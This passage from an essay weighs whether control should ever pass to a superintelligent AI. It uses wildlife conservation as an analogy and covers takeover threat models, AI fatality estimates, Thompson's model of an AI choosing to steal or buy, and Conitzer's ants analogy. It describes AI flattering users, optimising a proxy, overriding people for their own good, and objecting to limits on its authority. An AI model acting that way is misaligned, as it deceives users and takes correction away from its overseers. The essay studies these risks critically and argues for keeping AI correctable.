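Zvi Mowshowitz is more troubled by what everyone else is proposing. He writes that most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He praises a post by Boaz Barak that proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them from becoming dangerous. But he points out that even this would require a cap on how fast AI advances, and that Barak doesn't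 know a good way to set one.

OpenAI had proposed a related limit a few days earlier. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

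Altman had put the point more bluntly earlier in the month, saying that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei complained that statements like this are slogans about human control, which rival executives repeat "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). An enforceable limit would be a good answer to this complaint.

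In a British government statement on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and that elected governments should shape its future. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. He also wants developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and the public to be confident that AI is a force for good.

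Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the most important of these goals. Burnham's advisers at the AI Security Institute had written to him the day before that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute also told him how far companies already rely on AI to develop new models. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

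### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone could verify that an AI was safe to put in charge. Alexander's case applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned, and testing alone provides limited evidence of that. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. Over a million important decisions, it could still get nearly 1,000 wrong. The tests would also be run while people could still correct the system, so people would learn little from them about how it would behave once nobody could.

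Researchers may eventually learn to inspect a system's goals directly, which would help more than any number of tests. Supporters of handover can point out that nobody verifies human leaders before giving them power either, but voters can remove a bad leader after a few years, and even dictators die. If nobody ever manages to verify alignment, Alexander's argument gives no reason to hand over anything. The practical danger is that companies or governments will hand over control anyway, because they fear a rival will do it first.

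Consent would be a problem even if verification were not. In a referendum, a large majority might vote to hand lasting control to an AI, but many people would still have voted against it, and their grandchildren would have had no vote. Countries often make long-lasting decisions this way, but they can usually amend a constitution or leave a treaty. If an AI had lasting control, people would have no way to withdraw their consent.

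Forethought replies that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, because there may one day be huge numbers of digital minds with no political voice. It suggests that giving AI systems basic political rights may be one of the best ways to hand off. If digital minds turn out to have interests that matter morally, that is a strong argument for including them. But giving AI systems a vote is very different from giving one AI lasting control, because human voters would still have a say.

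Even if an AI were certainly benevolent and everyone had agreed to put it in charge, people would still disagree about whether it matters that they no longer govern themselves, so long as they are healthy, safe and content. The experiments in which monkeys preferred to choose the order of their tasks suggest that choosing is part of some animals' welfare. If the same is true of people, a benevolent AI would leave them plenty of choices.

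Some critics would not find that enough. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects to a future in which "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential. Zhou describes watching a friend use Claude to set a speed record, within a couple of days, in a video game the friend had never tried to play fast. It is hard to say what the friend had achieved. People in such a future might be content and still have lost the chance to do difficult things that anyone needed done.

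In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Two towns might have residents who are equally well off and make the same everyday choices. In one, the council can overrule the AI that runs the services. In the other, the AI has final authority and has so far let people do as they please. On Pettit's view, only the first town is free. Someone certain of the AI's goodwill might not care about the difference, but anyone less certain has a practical reason to prefer the first town, because its council can still correct the AI's mistakes.

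## How far the wildlife record applies to AI

The risk from a protector nobody can correct depends partly on how often protectors go wrong. Cases like Oban's and Homey's don't show how often that happens, because researchers and reporters tend to write about projects that fail in surprising ways. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 conservation projects fail, and researchers write up half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. Someone who reads everything they publish will find 50 failures among 140 write-ups, and may conclude that about 36% of projects fail when the true figure is 10%. Published cases can also understate the failure rate, since agencies have little reason to publicize their own mistakes.

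### How often conservation helps

The best available figures come from *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024), which combined 665 trials from 186 studies. Each trial compared how biodiversity changed with and without a conservation measure. For example, if the number of frogs rose from 100 to 120 over five years in a reserve but fell from 100 to 90 outside it, the reserve helped.

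Conservation helped in about two-thirds of the trials. In 45.4%, biodiversity improved and did better than it would have without action, and in 20.6% it declined, but more slowly. In another 20.6%, biodiversity declined more than it would have without action, and in 11.6% it improved by less. The remaining 1.8% showed no difference.

Conservation did worse than doing nothing in about a third of trials, but these counts treat tiny and huge differences alike, and if a method had no effect, chance alone would make about half of its trials look harmful. *The positive impact of conservation action* warns in its supplement that counting trials can mislead, and it relies more on the average size of the effect. The average effect was positive and very large, at 3.24 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large. The scale depends on how much results vary, which the study team had to estimate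 from the rates of change themselves, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

The team also found few signs that researchers had left failures unpublished. However, half of the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and statistical tests can't account for projects that nobody studied.

All these figures measure biodiversity, not the interests of individuals. The trials tracked things like population size, breeding success and remaining habitat. The team left out studies only of effects on people or on introduced species. The largest gains came from controlling invasive and other problem species, which often means killing animals, and a trial could count as a success however much those animals suffered.

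Few of the studies covered methods that involve looking after individual animals. One dealt with supplementary feeding and five with captive breeding and release. Half of the datasets covered less than five years, too short to show whether transplanted sheep will ever migrate. The two-thirds figure is good evidence that conservation is usually better than neglect for species and ecosystems, but very weak evidence of how often protectors serve the individuals in their care.

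### Where people and AI differ from wildlife and its managers

Even an exact failure rate for conservation would not apply directly to AI, most obviously because people can speak, organise and refuse. Homey the elephant could resist by breaking a fence, but he had no way to take the wildlife department to court or warn other elephants.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) shows how people's ability to retaliate might restrain even a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for them. In his model, an AI wants zinc that people own. Suppose it gains 5 by buying the zinc and 9 by stealing it, but takes a net loss of 3 if people punish the theft. If the theft costs people 6 and punishing it costs them 4, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If punishing it costs them 8, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

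Thompson then considers what protection people would have left if they couldn't punish the AI. They might move to a rival AI that takes less. If they can't leave, a patient AI would still let them keep enough to go on producing, as a shrewd autocrat does with taxpayers. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

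All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants. Mountain gorillas bring in money from tourists, but most species give people no such reason to protect them, and people would no longer give AI one if it did all the useful work. Even an AI that wanted people's output would have a reason to keep them healthy, as a farmer does with cows, but not necessarily to let them run their own lives.

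People also build and train the systems that might protect them, which is probably their biggest advantage over wildlife. The cheetahs could not choose Kuno's managers, but a developer can test, retrain or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. However, a few companies do most of the training, and many of the people a system protects can decide only whether to use it.

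AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including centuries of complaints about meddling rulers, doctors and parents. Wildlife managers have no such accounts from the animals they dart, so an AI system should misunderstand people much less often than managers misunderstand animals. But it won't necessarily act on what it understands, and the same writing includes plenty of arguments for ruling people for their own good.

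Conservationists are usually repairing damage that people caused, such as the shooting of condors or the introduction of possums to New Zealand. This gives them a reason to step in that an AI system would often lack. It also gives them a rough stopping point, when the threat has gone. A system that tries to improve people's lives has no undamaged past to restore, and can always find something else to improve. In this respect, protection by AI could be even harder to end than protection of wildlife.

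### Would AI preserve people as people preserve nature?

Humans go to great lengths to save weaker species, and some people take this as a reason to hope that a powerful AI might do the same for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this wishful thinking in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods.

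Their main reason is that they expect AI to have strange, complicated desires unlike people's, so it probably wouldn't want to preserve anything in the way people do. They add that the human urge to preserve nature is a poor model, because people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out largely unnoticed, and many would gladly be rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

People might also change what they preserve. Screwworm larvae eat living animals, and with good enough technology people might alter the larvae to inject an anaesthetic, or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent, and preserve humanity without loneliness or without music.

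This last argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require the AI to have strange goals. A system whose only goal was to raise people's welfare might count loneliness as a harm and remove it, along with the things people do because they are lonely, such as looking for friends.

The claim about strange desires is easier to dispute. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to be kind, so some concern for people might survive even if the training went partly wrong. A little might be enough to keep people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that an AI in control of everything could eventually reach. The notes still put the expected death toll of a takeover at about half of everyone alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. These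 figures are one researcher's rough guesses. They also count people as survivors if they are living in shelters while the AI's industry boils the oceans, which would be like the condors' years in zoos, but with no plan for release.

People might fare better if AI systems had favourite species, as people do. Much of their training text is about humans, so humans would probably be among the favourites, as pandas are for people. But people don't leave their favourite species alone. For example, every kākāpō carries a radio transmitter.

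Soares also discusses horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Many horses are still around, although they are no longer economically useful, because some people enjoy having them. He agrees that an AI that felt this way about people wouldn't kill them, but objects that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people like that.

### Ants and anteater farms

Developers might solve that problem and build an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that this could still go badly if the AI's intelligence is as far beyond people's as people's is beyond ants'. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their wishes, as the ants understand them, and describes seven ways this might turn out.

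| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never learn about disease, so they can't help when one strikes |
| Whatever brings them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and leave it alone |
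| Give information, but never act | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways an ant would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the anthill and its surroundings unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to defend ants, who must stay on Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A divided council decides to send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

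The ants couldn't have forbidden anteater farms in advance, because they couldn't conceive of a farm. Similarly, Oban, a cheetah, couldn't have a view about being flown to India. The council in the last row still faces this difficulty, because an ant that understood spaceships would be a very different creature, and it isn't clear that there is an answer to what it would want. Conitzer suggests that the council might fall back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would mostly reflect the council's idea of what is good for ants.

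An AI might never be that far beyond people. Conitzer considers whether people could still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, but he doubts it, partly because physicists have made so little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. He finds it more realistic that an AI could become dangerous by outdoing people in a few respects, such as speed or engineering, while understanding the world less well in others. Current approaches to alignment may suit an AI like that.

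People can also judge an option without understanding how it works. A patient can decide whether to have an operation if her surgeon explains how it is likely to affect her life, but nobody can explain such effects to an ant. The explanation protects the patient only if the surgeon is honest and she can picture the effects.

### What an analogy can establish

The hopeful story about conservation and the gloomy one about ants are both arguments by analogy. *Analogy bank for AI safety* explains such arguments with an example: governments regulate cigarettes, AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the ways that matter.

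Critics of these arguments complain that people pick whichever comparison supports what they already believe. Someone worried about AI may compare it to a chimpanzee that grows up and attacks its owner, even though a golden retriever would fit the known facts about as well. They would prefer arguments based on how AI systems work and behave.

That is good advice where the evidence exists, but nobody has yet observed an AI system exercising lasting power over a population. For now, wildlife cases can suggest what to look for. A failure is likely to recur in AI only if its cause is also present there. The risks of sedating a cheetah don't apply to chatbots, but any protector can end up optimizing for a proxy measure, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks.

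### Ignorance, objectives and power

If a protector fails but would have changed course had it known the truth, the cause was ignorance. In India, conservationists removed an invasive alga by hand, which broke it into pieces that spread and grew elsewhere. According to the University of Oxford's *Conservation actions are effective at halting and reversing biodiversity loss*, they could now try a different method that is more likely to work.

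A more capable protector should make fewer mistakes like this, because it would foresee more side effects and notice the rest sooner. Langhammer and colleagues found that more recent studies were more likely to show benefits. This fits the idea that conservationists learn from their failures, though better funding could also explain it. An AI system could still be ignorant about anything new, including how people change once it starts looking after them.

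If the protector would have acted the same way had it known the result, because it wanted that result or didn't mind it, the fault lies in its objective. The Bureau of Land Management already knows that it removes healthy horses, so a perfect census would only help it meet its population ceiling more exactly. Greater capability can ease the conflict, since a cheap contraceptive that lasted many years would keep a herd small without round-ups. But it also lets a protector pursue a bad objective more thoroughly.

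In other cases the protector has the information it needs, but nothing obliges it to act. The US Fish and Wildlife Service took 14 years to act on biologists' advice to let Mexican wolves settle outside their recovery area. It may have had other reasons for the delay, such as opposition from ranchers, but it didn't lack information, and the wolves had no way to hurry it. Greater capability would probably make such failures of power worse. A protector that can do more by itself needs less cooperation from those it protects, and they find it harder to check its reasons.

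Most real failures have more than one cause. The Sri Lankan officials who moved Homey may not have known at first that he would walk home. They may also have cared more about calming a village than about what happened to him, and nothing stopped them from moving him a third time. ChatGPT's flattery came from a bad objective, but it might have done much more damage if users had been unable to complain.

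### Would a wise protector hold back?

One reply is that a sufficiently wise protector would restrain itself because it would understand how much people value making their own choices. Greater capability would then correct a protector's objective as well as its ignorance. Conitzer thinks that trusting an AI to do this depends partly on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI would be more likely than people to discover them. But people might not like what it found, since the right thing to do could be to let humanity gradually die out.

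An AI trained on so much human writing would probably know that people value their autonomy. But it could still give their choices little weight, just as a good con artist can understand what his victims care about and still cheat them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument about the kind master to an AI that both understands and cares, and concludes that people would be its pets. He thinks that even if the AI asked people what they wanted and listened carefully, they would not be free, because a free people must also be able to stop a government whose reasons don't convince them. He also doubts that designers could build an AI that could never want to act against people's interests, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would make any mistake in its idea of those interests permanent too.

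Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by this reasoning people should also hope that there is no God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with them at will. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. He argues that an AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that couldn't. Luck concludes that people should want a protector that leaves them as free as possible but can still interfere when that is right, and compares this to good parenting. He isn't confident that a superintelligent AI would be such a protector.

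The example is persuasive, but the AI in it is protecting the aliens, which Mill would have allowed. The example therefore doesn't support overriding people for their own good. Parents do override children for their own good, but their authority ends at an age set by law, and courts can step in sooner.

It would also be hard to recognise a wise protector. An AI that leaves people alone because it values their autonomy looks the same as one that hasn't yet found a reason to interfere. People could learn more from whether it accepts limits that would still bind it if it changed its mind, such as authority that expires unless people renew it. A protector wise enough to know it could be wrong would have a good reason to accept such limits. It might object that a limit could one day stop it from saving lives, and it might be right. But an overconfident protector would make the same objection,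 and people couldn't easily tell the two apart.
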